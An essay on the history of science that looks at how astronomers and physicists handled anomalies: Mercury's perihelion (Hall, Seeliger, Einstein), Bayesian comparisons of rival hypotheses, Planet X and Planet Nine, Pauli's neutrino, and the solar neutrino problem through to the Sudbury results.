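In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall tried changing the law of gravity itself. In the terms used here, this was a change to the core theory and not a rescue. Hall, in *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury*, first ran through the explanations that had already failed. The Sun might be flattened, for example, which would turn Mercury's ellipse, but measurements showed it to be almost exactly round. He then supposed that gravity weakens with distance raised to a power slightly different from 2:

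force ∝ 1/r^(2 + δ)

For a nearly circular orbit, this moves the perihelion forward by about πδ radians, or 648,000 × δ arcseconds, per revolution. Mercury makes 415 revolutions a century. To get 43 arcseconds a century, Hall needed δ = 0.00000016, which gives an advance of 0.104 arcseconds per revolution.

That calculation doesn't depend on distance, so every orbiting body should show the same advance per revolution, which gives the hypothesis many independent tests. Berche and Medina write that Hall's exponent spoiled the results for the other planets, but the figures of the time don't seem to support this. Hall's exponent predicts an advance of about 10 arcseconds a century for the Earth and 5.5 for Mars. Astronomers were then reporting unexplained advances of 11 and 9, both very uncertain.

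Hall's law did not fit the Moon. The Moon goes round the Earth more than 1,300 times a century, so under Hall's law its closest point should move forward by an extra 139 arcseconds per century. Astronomers knew the Moon's motion far too well to have missed that, and Sheehan and Misch report that astronomers recognised the problem almost at once. Hall himself had written that any flaw in Newton's law would probably show first in fast-moving bodies "such as our Moon and the planet Mercury".

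### Dust

The German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger again proposed unseen matter, but in a form that would not appear as a point of light in eclipse photographs. In *Das Zodiakallicht und die empirischen Glieder in der Bewegung der innern Planeten*, Seeliger (1907) connected Mercury's motion with the zodiacal light, a faint glow of sunlight scattered by dust between the planets. He supposed that there was enough of this dust for its gravity to disturb the planets.

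Woltjer (1914) tested the idea in *On Seeliger's hypothesis about the anomalies in the motion of the inner planets*. He explains that Seeliger modelled the dust as two very flat clouds centred on the Sun, one inside Mercury's orbit and one reaching beyond the Earth's. Seeliger fitted the unexplained motions of the four inner planets by choosing the density of each cloud, two angles for the tilt of the inner one, and a slow rotation of the astronomers' frame of reference. He also had some freedom in choosing the clouds' shapes. The dimensions and density that Woltjer lists give the inner cloud a mass about 1.8 times Mercury's, close to what a single planet would have needed.

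Because Seeliger's hypothesis had five adjustable quantities, its good fit to the planets was weak evidence. Woltjer therefore calculated two effects that Seeliger had not considered. The first was on the tilt of the Earth's orbit, where Newcomb had found a difference of −0.22 arcseconds a century between observation and theory, with a probable error of 0.18. The dust would change the difference to +0.28, which is slightly worse but not enough to count against the hypothesis. The second was on the Moon, whose closest point to the Earth would move by about 2 arcseconds a century. That was too little to detect at the time, so it did not count against the hypothesis either.

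Seeliger's hypothesis had still not been refuted in 1914, but one of its two tests was inconclusive and it could hardly have failed the other. The review *Testing Big Bang Nucleosynthesis* says that a ring of dust or asteroids would have disturbed Mercury and Venus in ways that conflict with observation. That may be true of a simple ring, but Seeliger had adjusted his clouds to fit those planets. In his model, most of the effect on Mercury came from the inner cloud. The astronomer Willem de Sitter, commenting on Woltjer's paper, noted that this cloud's light would be invisible from the Earth because the cloud lay so close to the Sun.

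### Einstein's 43 arcseconds

Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity replaced Newton's law with a new account of gravity, in which matter curves space and time. In his paper of November 1915, *Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, he derived the advance of the perihelion on each orbit:

ε = 24π³a² / [T²c²(1 − e²)]

Here ε is the advance in radians per orbit, a is the planet's average distance from the Sun, T its period, e the eccentricity of its orbit and c the speed of light. For Mercury, a is 5.79 × 10¹⁰ metres, T is 7.60 × 10⁶ seconds and e is 0.206. The formula gives an advance of 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds, per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds a century.

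Astronomers had measured each of these quantities for other purposes, so Einstein had nothing to adjust, and his equations allowed only one answer. If the discrepancy had been 30 arcseconds or 60, Hall would have found an exponent to fit it, and Seeliger would have found a density.

Einstein knew the answer he wanted. In 1907 he wrote to a friend that he hoped to explain Mercury's motion with a new theory of gravity but had not yet succeeded. Getting Mercury's motion right may therefore have influenced which theory he was willing to publish, but it could not influence what that theory implied for Mercury. By Worrall's standard, the match counts as real support for the theory, although the anomaly had been known for 56 years.

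Einstein's formula fit the other planets less well. It gives advances of 4 arcseconds for the Earth and 1 for Mars, and Hall's exponent had come closer to the reported values of 11 and 9. Einstein replied that the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit is hard to locate. He multiplied each planet's advance by its eccentricity to allow for this, and only Mercury's result clearly exceeded the measurement error. Later observations have confirmed the small advances his formula predicts for the Earth and Venus.

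Einstein's theory also predicted that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by 1.7 arcseconds, which the dust hypothesis gave no reason to expect. The Lick astronomers had already realigned the tubes of one of their Vulcan cameras to look for this bending. Clouds blocked their view near Kiev in 1914, and their results from the 1918 eclipse were inconclusive. British expeditions reported the predicted bending in 1919.

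### How much did the failed searches prove?

Costa compares relativity with Newton's law plus unseen matter near the Sun. Costa gives the precession caused by this matter a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 20 arcseconds, and takes the observed anomaly to be 43 arcseconds with an error of 0.5. The Newtonian hypothesis then predicts a wide range of anomalies, with a standard deviation of √(20² + 0.5²), or about 20. Its probability density at 43 (the probability per arcsecond) is about 0.0020. Relativity predicts exactly 43, apart from measurement error, and has a density there of 0.80. The Bayes factor is therefore 0.80/0.0020, or about 400 in favour of relativity, before accounting for the searches.

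Costa then treats the searches as a second measurement of θ, with result 0 and error 5. This narrows the range of θ to a standard deviation of

1/√(1/20² + 1/5²) ≈ 4.85 arcseconds

and 43 is now almost nine standard deviations from zero. With these inputs, the density at 43 falls to 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ and the Bayes factor rises to 7.5 × 10¹⁷. (Costa prints 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ and 6 × 10¹⁷, a slip that changes nothing important.)

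The assumptions matter a great deal more than the slip:

| What one assumes | Bayes factor for relativity |
|---|---|
| Costa's figures, before the searches | 400 |
| The same, but unseen matter can only push the perihelion forward | 200 |
| Costa's figures, but with an anomaly of 45 ± 5, as Einstein quoted it | 40 |
| Costa's figures, after the searches | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| The searches exclude a planet but cannot detect dust, and dust had a 1 in 10 share of the Newtonian hypothesis | 4,000 |

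The second row reflects that a mass inside Mercury's orbit and near its plane can't turn the ellipse backward, so half of Costa's range was never available. The last row matters most, because an eclipse photograph records points of light and doesn't measure the pull of all the matter near the Sun to within 5 arcseconds. If Vulcan was a planet, the 1908 plates were at least as damaging as Costa assumes. But they had almost no bearing on Seeliger's dust, and against the dust alone the factor stays at about 400.

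Costa concludes that relativity wins whatever the prior odds, unless they are absurdly lopsided. This holds when the rival is Newton's law with an unseen planet, but not when it is Newton's law with dust. A physicist in December 1915 who thought Newton's law with dust a thousand times more probable than Einstein's new theory would still have favoured Newton by 2.5 to 1 after weighing the Mercury evidence. That physicist would have needed further evidence, such as the bending of starlight, to change sides.

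### Planet X and Planet Nine

Astronomers went on inferring planets from the motions of other bodies. Small errors seemed to remain in the position of Uranus even after they had allowed for Neptune, and in 1915 the American astronomer Percival Lowell attributed these errors to a "Planet X" of about seven Earth masses. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh, searching at Lowell's observatory, found Pluto about six degrees from one of the predicted positions. The discovery seemed to repeat the success with Neptune, but Pluto turned out to have only about 1/450 of the Earth's mass, much too little to disturb Uranus. It lay near the predicted position by chance.

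The error was in a different auxiliary hypothesis, the assumed mass of Neptune. Voyager 2's path past Neptune in 1989 showed that the planet was about half a per cent lighter than astronomers had assumed. When Myles Standish recalculated the orbits with the new mass in 1993, the apparent anomaly in Uranus's orbit that Lowell had tried to explain disappeared.

Konstantin Batygin and Michael Brown proposed Planet Nine in 2016 based on a different kind of evidence, the orbits of some of the most distant known icy bodies beyond Neptune. These orbits are elongated and point in roughly the same direction, and a large planet could keep them that way. In their 2019 review, Batygin and colleagues suggested that the planet has five to ten times Earth's mass and an average distance of 400 to 800 AU from the Sun. Other astronomers doubt that the orbits of such bodies are aligned overall, because astronomers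 can find them only where and when they point their telescopes. In 2021, Kevin Napier and colleagues showed that the objects from three well-documented surveys were consistent with orbits pointing evenly in all directions.

Like Vulcan, the proposed planet has no single predicted position, so Brown and Batygin simulated many possible versions of it and checked which ones existing surveys would have caught. By 2024 they and Matthew Holman had used three surveys to exclude about 78 per cent of the versions, without finding the planet. If a search has a 78 per cent chance of finding a planet that is there, its failure multiplies the odds on the planet by 0.22, so even odds would drop to about 1 to 4.5. That is a substantial drop, but far smaller than Vulcan's in 1908. The remaining versions are mostly faint and distant, and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images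 in 2025, should be able to detect many of them.

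## How did Pauli's undetected particle save the conservation of energy?

In beta decay, the nucleus of a radioactive atom emits an electron and becomes the nucleus of another element. By the late 1920s, physicists had found that some of the energy the nucleus should release was missing. The Austrian physicist Wolfgang Pauli explained the loss in 1930 with an unseen particle, much as Le Verrier had explained the irregularities in Uranus's orbit with an unseen planet. Pauli kept the core theory, the conservation of energy, and changed the auxiliary hypothesis that only the electron carries the energy away. Galle found Neptune within a month of Le Verrier's final prediction, but physicists took more than 25 years to detect Pauli's particle.

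### The missing energy

Nuclei of one kind all have the same mass, and so do the nuclei they turn into. The mass lost in the decay therefore fixes the energy released:

Q = (M₁ − M₂ − mₑ)c²

where M₁ and M₂ are the masses of the nucleus before and after, mₑ is the mass of the electron and c is the speed of light. If a nucleus at rest emits only an electron, conservation of momentum requires the electron and the remaining nucleus to move apart with equal and opposite momentum. Conservation of energy requires their energies of motion to add up to Q. Only one speed for the electron satisfies both conditions, so every electron from the same kind of nucleus should come out with the same energy.

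The electron should also get nearly all of the energy, because the nucleus is so much heavier. Radium E, a form of bismuth, emits electrons with up to 1.05 million electronvolts (MeV). An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. The recoiling nucleus would take only about 6 electronvolts.

Other radioactive nuclei emit alpha particles, which have fixed energies. Franklin's *The Prehistory of the Neutrino* describes how James Chadwick found in 1914 that the energies of electrons from beta decay instead form a continuous spectrum, from almost nothing up to a maximum. For radium E, the average electron energy is only about 0.39 MeV.

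Lise Meitner in Berlin thought that the electrons started with equal energies and lost different amounts on the way out, for instance by hitting other electrons or producing gamma rays. Charles Ellis and William Wooster at Cambridge tested this by putting radium E in a calorimeter with walls thick enough to stop the electrons, and measuring the heat. An electron that lost energy inside the source would warm the source instead of the walls, leaving the total heat unchanged. The heat per decay should therefore be about 1.05 MeV if every electron started with that energy, but should match their average energy if they started with different energies.

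Radium E turns into polonium, whose alpha particles also heated the calorimeter. But polonium decays far more slowly, so Ellis and Wooster could separate the two sources of heat by watching how the total changed over time. In 1927 they reported 0.344 ± 0.040 MeV per decay. This agreed with the average and fell short of the maximum by more than 17 times the stated error. Meitner and Wilhelm Orthmann repeated the measurement with better equipment and got 0.337 ± 0.020 MeV. Gamma rays might have carried energy out through the walls, but Meitner looked for them with counters and found none. She wrote to Ellis that he was completely right and that she did not understand the result at all.

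Duhem's argument applies to this result. Ellis and Wooster would have expected 1.05 MeV only if the electrons all started with the same energy, nothing else escaped and, as Cassini (2012) points out in *La invención del neutrino*, energy was conserved.

### Bohr's proposal

In 1929 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed giving up strict conservation of energy, which would have changed the core theory rather than rescued it. He suggested that beta decay conserves energy only on average over many decays, so one nucleus may release too much and another too little.

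The idea was more reasonable than it looks now. Quantum mechanics had recently forced physicists to abandon several classical laws, and most of the evidence for energy conservation came from large objects. Arthur Compton's X-ray experiments had provided evidence for it in single collisions between light and electrons, but a decaying nucleus might follow other rules. Physicists also believed that nuclei contained electrons, but quantum mechanics gave absurd answers about them. According to Brown's *The idea of the neutrino*, George Gamow marked the passages on nuclear electrons in his textbook manuscript with skulls and crossbones.

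Bohr had made a similar proposal in 1924, when he and two colleagues suggested that energy conservation was only statistical when atoms emit and absorb light. Experiments refuted that idea. According to *Diagnosing Disagreements* (2019), Paul Dirac wrote to Bohr in 1929 that he would keep conservation "at all costs" and would sooner give up the idea that matter consists of separate atoms and electrons. Bohr hoped that his new proposal might also explain where stars get their energy. Pauli told him not to publish, and to "let the stars shine in peace".

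Pauli's best argument, which Gauderis quotes in *Pauli’s Idea of the Neutrino*, was about a sealed box of decaying nuclei. If Bohr was right, the weight of the box would change although nothing went in or out, because energy has weight. Its electric charge would stay the same, and Pauli could see no reason why charge should be conserved if energy was not. Like Le Verrier's appeal to the good record of Newton's law, this argument bears on the odds one should start with. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) puts those odds at about 20 to 1 for Pauli by counting the conservation laws that Bohr's idea breaks.

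### The letter of 4 December 1930

Pauli set out his alternative, which he called a "desperate remedy", in a letter to a meeting of radioactivity experts in Tübingen. He suggested that nuclei also contain light particles with no electric charge, and that one of them leaves with each electron. The energies of the electron and the neutral particle always add up to the same total, but the split can vary, so the electrons have a continuous spectrum. The neutral particle passes through the calorimeter and carries its energy away. Pauli admitted that the idea might seem improbable, since someone would probably have seen such particles long ago if they existed.

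He also had a second problem in view, concerning two nuclei that do not decay at all. Protons and electrons each have a spin (a built-in angular momentum) of one half, in the units physicists use. An even number of such particles has a whole-number total spin, and an odd number has a total of a half, one and a half, and so on. The total also determines the nucleus's "statistics", meaning whether several identical nuclei can share one quantum state. On the accepted model, nitrogen-14 contained 14 protons and 7 electrons, an odd number. But the spectrum of nitrogen gas showed that the nucleus has spin 1 and behaves like an even number of particles. Lithium-6 presented the same difficulty. Adding one of Pauli's particles for each electron makes both numbers even:

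| Nucleus | Model of 1930 | With Pauli's particles | Modern model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen-14 | 14 protons + 7 electrons = 21 | 21 + 7 = 28 | 7 protons + 7 neutrons = 14 |
| Lithium-6 | 6 protons + 3 electrons = 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 3 protons + 3 neutrons = 6 |

Pauli was mistaken to connect the two anomalies, although the fact that one hypothesis seemed to remove both would normally count in its favour. In 1932 Chadwick discovered the heavy particle now called the neutron, but he took it for a tightly bound proton and electron, which would have left nitrogen with 21 particles. Over the next two years physicists came to accept the neutron as a particle in its own right, with spin one half, which solved the nitrogen problem without Pauli's particle. Arns (2001) writes in *Detecting the Neutrino* that neither Pauli nor Bohr realised at first that the problems needed separate remedies.

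Pauli was also wrong to put his particle inside the nucleus. He later recalled dropping that idea before he spoke about the particle in Pasadena in June 1931. Brown doubts this, because Samuel Goudsmit, who heard the talk, reported four months later that in Pauli's account magnetic forces held the particles in the nucleus.

The argument from spin still applied, in a different form. When carbon-14 decays into nitrogen-14, both nuclei contain a total of 14 protons and neutrons, so both have whole-number spin. The electron has spin one half, so it cannot balance the angular momentum alone, but an electron and another particle of spin one half can. The same holds for every beta decay, so Bohr would have had to give up the conservation of angular momentum too.

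### A sharp upper limit

Pauli thought measuring the upper end of the electron spectrum could decide between him and Bohr. If an electron and an unseen particle share a fixed energy Q, as Pauli proposed, no electron can have more than Q, and the spectrum must stop there. If energy is conserved only on average, as Bohr suggested, some electrons must carry more than the energy difference between the two nuclei to make up for those that carry less. Nothing then sets a maximum, and the number of electrons should fall gradually at higher energies. For radium E, the energy difference between the nuclei would be about 0.34 MeV on Bohr's view and 1.05 MeV on Pauli's.

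The measurement was difficult because very few electrons have energies near the top of the spectrum. In a letter of April 1933, quoted in Jarlskog's *Birth of the neutrino, from Pauli to the Reines-Cowan experiment*, Pauli wrote that the sharp limits found by Bernice Sargent, a doctoral student at Cambridge, had brought him back to his old idea.

Ellis and Nevill Mott answered the question in a paper later that year, arguing that the spectrum has a sharp upper limit equal to the energy difference between the two nuclei. They tested this with thorium C, which can reach the same final nucleus by emitting an electron and then an alpha particle, or the other way round. When they counted each beta decay at its maximum electron energy, the two routes released the same total energy. They added that if the missing energy vanished, energy was not conserved even on average, because the electrons often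 had less than the maximum energy and never had more.

This counted heavily against Bohr's original proposal, but it did not exclude a law under which beta decay destroys energy and never creates it. Pauli objected to such a law at the Solvay conference in Brussels in October 1933 because it would make beta decay irreversible in time, but that was again an argument about plausibility. At a London conference a year later, Guido Beck and Kurt Sitte's theory, which did not conserve energy, still got as much time as its main rival.

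### Fermi's theory

Enrico Fermi published that rival, a theory of beta decay, soon after hearing Pauli speak in Brussels. By then physicists were calling Pauli's light particle the neutrino, Italian for "little neutral one". Fermi assumed that nuclei contain neither electrons nor neutrinos. In his theory, a neutron creates both particles as it turns into a proton, just as an atom creates the light it emits.

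Bilenky (2012), in *Neutrino. History of a unique particle*, gives the resulting formula for the simplest decays. If the neutrino has no mass, the number of electrons with energy of motion T is

N(T) ∝ F × p × (T + mₑc²) × (Q − T)²

where p is the electron's momentum and F corrects for the electric pull of the nucleus. The last factor comes from the neutrino, which takes the remaining energy Q − T, and it brings the curve to zero exactly at the limit. Once Q is known, only the height of the curve is left to adjust. A neutrino with mass would change the shape near the top end, and W. J. Henderson's measurements of 1934 suggested that its mass was much smaller than the electron's, perhaps zero. Bohr's proposal did not imply any particular curve.

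Within months, Irène Curie and Frédéric Joliot made nuclei that emit positrons, the positively charged counterparts of electrons. Hardly anyone thought that nuclei contained positrons, so the discovery further supported Fermi's assumption that decay creates the particles it emits.

Fermi's theory was wrong in some details. He had chosen one of five possible mathematical forms for the force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Experiment in Physics*, faulty evidence led specialists to settle on a wrong combination of these forms in the early 1950s. They corrected it in 1958. These errors did little to weaken the case for the neutrino, because the factor (Q − T)² appears in all five forms.

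In a 1936 note, Bohr cited the success of Fermi's theory and withdrew his doubts about energy conservation in beta decay. The same note defended conservation against a new challenge. Robert Shankland in Chicago had reported that when gamma rays bounce off electrons, the scattered ray and the recoiling electron do not appear together as often as they must if each collision conserves energy. Dirac, who had earlier insisted on conservation, now proposed that it was only statistical. *Visions of Revolutions* (2011) places this proposal among other radical ideas of the decade. Experimenters elsewhere, including J. C. Jacobsen at Bohr's own institute, repeated the test and found the coincidences that Shankland had missed.

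### Catching a neutrino

Fermi's theory also implied that the reaction can run backwards, so that a nucleus absorbs a neutrino and emits an electron or a positron. In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls estimated how often this happens. The chance depends on the cross section σ, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutrino. The same nuclear quantity governs decay and absorption, so a slow decay means a small σ. An area equals an area multiplied by a time and divided by the half-life, and for the first two they took the largest length and time that seemed possible, ħ/(mₑc) and ħ/(mₑc²), where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a half-life of three minutes,

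σ < (3.9 × 10⁻¹¹ cm)² × (1.3 × 10⁻²¹ s) / (180 s) ≈ 10⁻⁴⁴ cm²

A neutrino would on average cross 10¹⁶ kilometres of solid matter, about a thousand light years, before a nucleus absorbed it. Pauli had guessed that its penetrating power was about ten times that of a gamma ray. Bethe and Peierls concluded that there was "no practically possible way of observing the neutrino".

They had derived this from measured half-lives, not from a failed search, although it looks like an excuse that protects a theory from every test. It also meant that failing to see neutrinos, unlike failing to see Vulcan, was no evidence against them, since nobody would have seen them even if they existed. In 1934 Maurice Nahmias searched for them with a shielded radioactive source in Holborn Underground station in London and found nothing, but his search could have succeeded only if the neutrino were strongly magnetic,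 as Pauli had first supposed.

Nuclear reactors improved the chances of detecting neutrinos because they produce them in enormous numbers. Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan of the Los Alamos laboratory had first planned to drop a detector down a shaft beside an exploding atomic bomb. In 1953 they instead set up a detector at a reactor in Hanford, Washington. They counted 2.55 events a minute with the reactor on and 2.14 with it off. The difference was only twice its margin of error, and Cowan wrote in the laboratory notebook that "we have not proved anything".

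Their second experiment, at the Savannah River reactor in South Carolina, had better protection against cosmic rays. Two tanks of water with dissolved cadmium stood between three tanks of a liquid that flashes when radiation passes through it. If a neutrino (strictly an antineutrino) hits a proton in the water, the proton turns into a neutron and emits a positron. The positron meets an electron almost at once, and the two turn into a pair of 0.511 MeV gamma rays that travel in opposite directions. The neutron moves through the water for a few microseconds until a cadmium nucleus captures it and emits more gamma rays, totaling about 9 MeV. Few other events produce two flashes in the liquid with the same order, energies and delay.

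Reines and Cowan recorded about three such events an hour that depended on the reactor. When they replaced part of the water with heavy water, which contains far fewer free protons, the rate fell as expected. In June 1956 they sent Pauli a telegram, and he replied that everything comes to him who knows how to wait.

Physicists accepted the result quickly, although Arns notes that nobody had repeated the experiment and that the published details did not all agree. In 1956 the rate seemed to match the predicted cross section of about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ cm². In 1957 physicists discovered that beta decay distinguishes left from right, which roughly doubled the prediction, and Reines and Cowan's revised measurement nearly doubled as well. The double flash and its dependence on the reactor and the protons were therefore much better evidence than the close agreement of 1956, which showed little.

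### Was it reasonable to believe in the neutrino before 1956?

Most physicists believed in Pauli's particle. Gauderis dates their consensus to shortly after Fermi's theory, and Franklin judges that experiments in the 1920s and 1930s gave convincing reasons to keep energy conservation. Cassini thinks physicists accepted the particle too early. In his view, Pauli's hypothesis was ad hoc in 1930 and became testable only within Fermi's theory, and the evidence for it was insufficient until the Savannah River experiment.

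"Ad hoc" seems too harsh in the sense used here, because the sharp upper limit was a test that did not need Fermi's theory. The hypothesis could also be tested through momentum. A massless particle with energy E carries momentum E/c, so if a neutrino leaves with the missing energy, the recoil of the nucleus should reveal a matching amount of missing momentum. Goudsmit's report of 1931 already mentioned a test of this kind. Later recoil experiments were consistent with the neutrino, and Arns says they showed no more than that. They seem to have shown somewhat more, since a theory in which energy disappears gives no reason for the missing energy and the missing momentum to match.

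But all this evidence came from the decaying nucleus itself. Richard Crane, who reviewed it in 1948, wrote that nearly every physicist found the neutrino a useful aid to thinking but that not all would say they believed in it. He thought the mystery would remain until someone detected a neutrino at a distance from the nucleus that had emitted it. By then physicists had strong evidence that something carried off energy, momentum and spin, but weaker evidence that it could cause a reaction elsewhere. The second claim depended on Fermi's theory being right about the reverse process, which nobody had observed. Luis Alvarez explained in 1949 that if experimenters could show that the reaction's cross section was below 10⁻⁴⁵ cm², physicists would have to re-examine the whole theory of the neutrino and might have to discard it.

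## Why were the missing solar neutrinos not the fault of the solar model?

The Sun shines by fusing hydrogen into helium. Each time four hydrogen nuclei become one helium nucleus, the Sun also emits two neutrinos, the particles Pauli had proposed to save the conservation of energy. In 1964 the chemist Raymond Davis and the physicist John Bahcall proposed testing this explanation by counting the neutrinos that reach the Earth. Davis found only about a third as many as Bahcall had predicted. Most physicists suspected Bahcall's model of the Sun, and more than thirty years passed before experiments showed that the error was in the accepted theory of neutrinos.

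### Atoms in a tank of cleaning fluid

Davis used a method that the physicist Bruno Pontecorvo had suggested in 1946, as Bilenky recounts. A neutrino that hits a nucleus of chlorine-37 can turn it into argon-37, a radioactive form of an unreactive gas. Dry-cleaning fluid is mostly chlorine. *Solar neutrinos and the primordial Sun* (Haxton, 2021) describes how Davis's team filled a steel tank with 100,000 gallons (about 380,000 litres) of it, 4,850 feet down in the Homestake gold mine in South Dakota. More than 10²¹ solar neutrinos crossed the tank every day, and typically one interacted.

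Each run had three steps:

1. The team left the tank alone for about two months. Waiting much longer gained little, because half of the argon-37 decays every 35 days.
2. They flushed the argon out of the fluid.
3. They counted the argon atoms one by one as the atoms decayed back into chlorine.

Physicists give the result in solar neutrino units (SNU), where one SNU is one capture per second for every 10³⁶ target atoms. Davis's tank held about 2.2 × 10³⁰ atoms of chlorine-37, so one SNU meant about 0.19 captures a day. *New Results on Solar Neutrinos* (2010) gives the final measurement as 2.56 ± 0.23 SNU and the prediction as 7.6. After two months the tank should have contained about 50 atoms of argon-37, but it contained about 17.

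The prediction came from a computer model that Bahcall and his colleagues fitted to the Sun's brightness, size, age and surface composition. They used it to calculate the core's temperature and the rate of each nuclear reaction there. The prediction was still very uncertain in 1968, when Davis announced his first result, an upper limit of 3 SNU. According to *Solar neutrinos* (2025), Bahcall considered five versions of the model that year, with predictions ranging from 4.4 to 21 SNU.

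### Three places to put the blame

Bahcall's prediction depended on Davis counting correctly, the model of the Sun being accurate, and neutrinos arriving in the form in which they left.

Davis might have been losing argon. To check, he used a neutron source to make argon-37 inside the tank and then recovered it. *Solar Neutrino Spectroscopy* (2017) reports that he collected close to 100 per cent of it, after which attention shifted to the Sun.

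The main suggestion there was that the core is slightly cooler than Bahcall thought. Davis's tank could not detect the low-energy neutrinos that make up most of the Sun's output. It mainly caught those from the decay of boron-8, which are only about 0.01 per cent of the total. Boron-8 forms in collisions between nuclei that repel each other strongly, so its production depends steeply on temperature. *Neutrino Astrophysics* (2012) puts the number of these neutrinos at about T²², where T is the core temperature. To cut the number to a third, T has to fall by a factor of

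(1/3)^(1/22) ≈ 0.95

An error of 5 per cent in a temperature that nobody could measure directly would have removed the anomaly.

The third suggestion came from Pontecorvo and Vladimir Gribov in 1969. Neutrinos come in different types. The Sun makes only electron neutrinos, and Davis's tank could detect only that type. Gribov and Pontecorvo proposed that some of the neutrinos turn into another type on the way, which physicists call oscillation. It happens if each type is a mixture of states with slightly different masses, because these states get out of step as they travel. With two types, the probability that an electron neutrino is still one after a distance L is

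P = 1 − sin²(2θ) × sin²(1.27 Δm² L / E)

where θ is the mixing angle, Δm² is the difference between the squares of the two masses (in electronvolts squared), L is in metres and E is the energy in MeV.

Which of these changes counts as a rescue depends on the theory one wanted to keep. A particle physicist could treat the Sun's core temperature as an auxiliary hypothesis and adjust it to save the accepted theory of neutrinos. An astronomer who trusted the solar model could save it by giving up the assumption that neutrinos do not change type.

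Most physicists chose to revise the solar model. As late as 1990, Howard Georgi and Michael Luke wrote that the problem most likely had nothing to do with particle physics. Sidney Drell later explained that the success of the standard model, the accepted theory of particles, had been "too dear to give up". Bahcall quotes both in *Solving the Mystery of the Missing Neutrinos* and finds their attitude understandable. The standard model had passed thousands of laboratory tests, whereas the solar model described complicated processes in conditions nobody could reproduce, and its prediction was very sensitive to small errors.

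This was a sensible way to set the starting odds, but the standard model's good record gave little support to its textbook assumption that neutrinos have no mass and therefore cannot oscillate. *After 60 years, here comes the Sun* (Cabrera, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing known at the time required neutrinos to be massless. Experiments had shown only that any mass was small. Bamford's warning about assumptions adopted for convenience applies here, since physicists were defending one they had hardly tested.

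Pontecorvo had discussed oscillation in 1967, a year before Davis's anomalous result, so it was not invented to explain that result either. He thought then that the Sun was too poorly understood for solar neutrinos to reveal it. But the proposal of 1969 had two weaknesses. Both θ and Δm² were unknown, so physicists could adjust them to fit. And over the distance from the Sun, the last factor in the formula usually averages out to one half, so P cannot fall below one half. That was not low enough to explain Davis's result, unless Δm² had a convenient value or there were more types of neutrino. Lincoln Wolfenstein in 1978, and Stanislav Mikheyev and Alexei Smirnov in 1985, showed that passing through the dense matter of the Sun can make many more neutrinos change type.

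### Ruling out a cooler Sun

For two decades, only Davis's experiment had data. By 1978, according to *The Evolution of Neutrino Astronomy*, everyone could see that the subject had reached an impasse.

In 1989 the Kamiokande experiment in Japan reported a count of solar neutrinos made by a completely different method from Davis's. It recorded flashes of light from electrons that the neutrinos had struck in a tank of water. It also found too few neutrinos, which made an error by Davis very unlikely, but its shortfall was somewhat smaller than his.

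Kamiokande's smaller shortfall counted against a cooler Sun. Kamiokande detected only boron-8 neutrinos, whereas Davis's tank also detected some from reactions that depend less on temperature. A cooler Sun would have reduced the boron-8 neutrinos most, so Kamiokande should have had the larger shortfall. In 1990 Bahcall and Hans Bethe compared the two experiments and concluded that if both were correct, no change to the solar model could explain the results.

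Two experiments with gallium, SAGE in Russia and GALLEX in Italy, then tested the idea at low energies. Physicists can calculate the number of low-energy neutrinos without knowing the core temperature precisely. Each helium nucleus that forms releases a known amount of energy, so the Sun's brightness shows how many form per second. Cabrera and colleagues put the uncertainty of this prediction at 0.6 per cent. Both experiments also found too few neutrinos. Sunlight takes tens of thousands of years to leave the core, so today's brightness reflects past fusion. A defender of the old neutrino physics could still use this delay to explain the shortfall, but only by assuming that the core had dimmed recently.

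Sound waves travelling through the Sun provided more evidence about its core. They make the Sun's surface light fluctuate, and astronomers can work out from the fluctuations how fast sound travels at each depth. In 1997 Bahcall and three colleagues reported that the measured speeds agreed with the solar model to about 0.1 per cent. The speed of sound in a hot gas varies with the square root of T/μ, where T is the temperature and μ is the average mass of the gas particles. If the core were 5 per cent cooler with the same composition, sound there would be about 2.5 per cent slower, which is about 25 times the reported discrepancy.

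The sound measurements are less conclusive than this suggests, because they determine the ratio of temperature to mean molecular weight, not temperature alone, and they are least precise in the innermost core, where the boron-8 neutrinos originate. The model's agreement with these measurements also got worse in the 2000s, when astronomers lowered their estimates of how much carbon, nitrogen and oxygen the Sun contains. Astronomers still disagree about how to restore the agreement. By 2000 the solar model seemed unlikely to be at fault, but nobody had yet shown that neutrinos change type.

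### Counting every type in one tank

The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory (SNO), in a Canadian nickel mine, detected neutrinos using 1,000 tonnes of heavy water. Each heavy hydrogen nucleus in the water contains a proton and a neutron, and neutrinos can break it up in two ways. Only an electron neutrino can turn the neutron into a proton, producing an electron, but a neutrino of any type can split the nucleus into a free proton and neutron. SNO could therefore measure both the number of electron neutrinos and the total number of all types. Poon, in *Recent Results from the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory*, calls the comparison a "model-independent test", because the two counts should agree if neutrinos never change type, whatever is happening inside the Sun.

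In June 2001 the team had only the first count, and compared it with data from Super-Kamiokande, a much larger successor to Kamiokande. Muon and tau neutrinos, the other two types, also scatter off electrons in water, but only about 0.15 times as readily as electron neutrinos. The count from scattering is therefore

electron neutrinos + 0.15 × other types

Super-Kamiokande's figure was 2.32 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second. A slightly later version of SNO's figure for electron neutrinos was 1.76 million. Dividing the difference of 0.56 million by 0.15 gives about 3.7 million neutrinos of the other types. Adding the electron neutrinos brings the total to about 5.5 million. The solar model predicted about 5 million.

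This inference relied on a small difference between two detectors' results. The following year, Ahmad, Allen and colleagues published both counts from SNO alone in *Direct Evidence for Neutrino Flavor Transformation from Neutral-Current Interactions*. The table compares these counts with what each explanation implies, taking the electron neutrino count as given.

| Millions per cm² per second | Electron neutrinos | All types |
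|---|---|---|
| Cooler Sun, neutrinos do not change | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Solar model correct, neutrinos change | 1.76 | about 5 |
| SNO's measurement | 1.76 ± 0.1 | 5.09 ± 0.6 |

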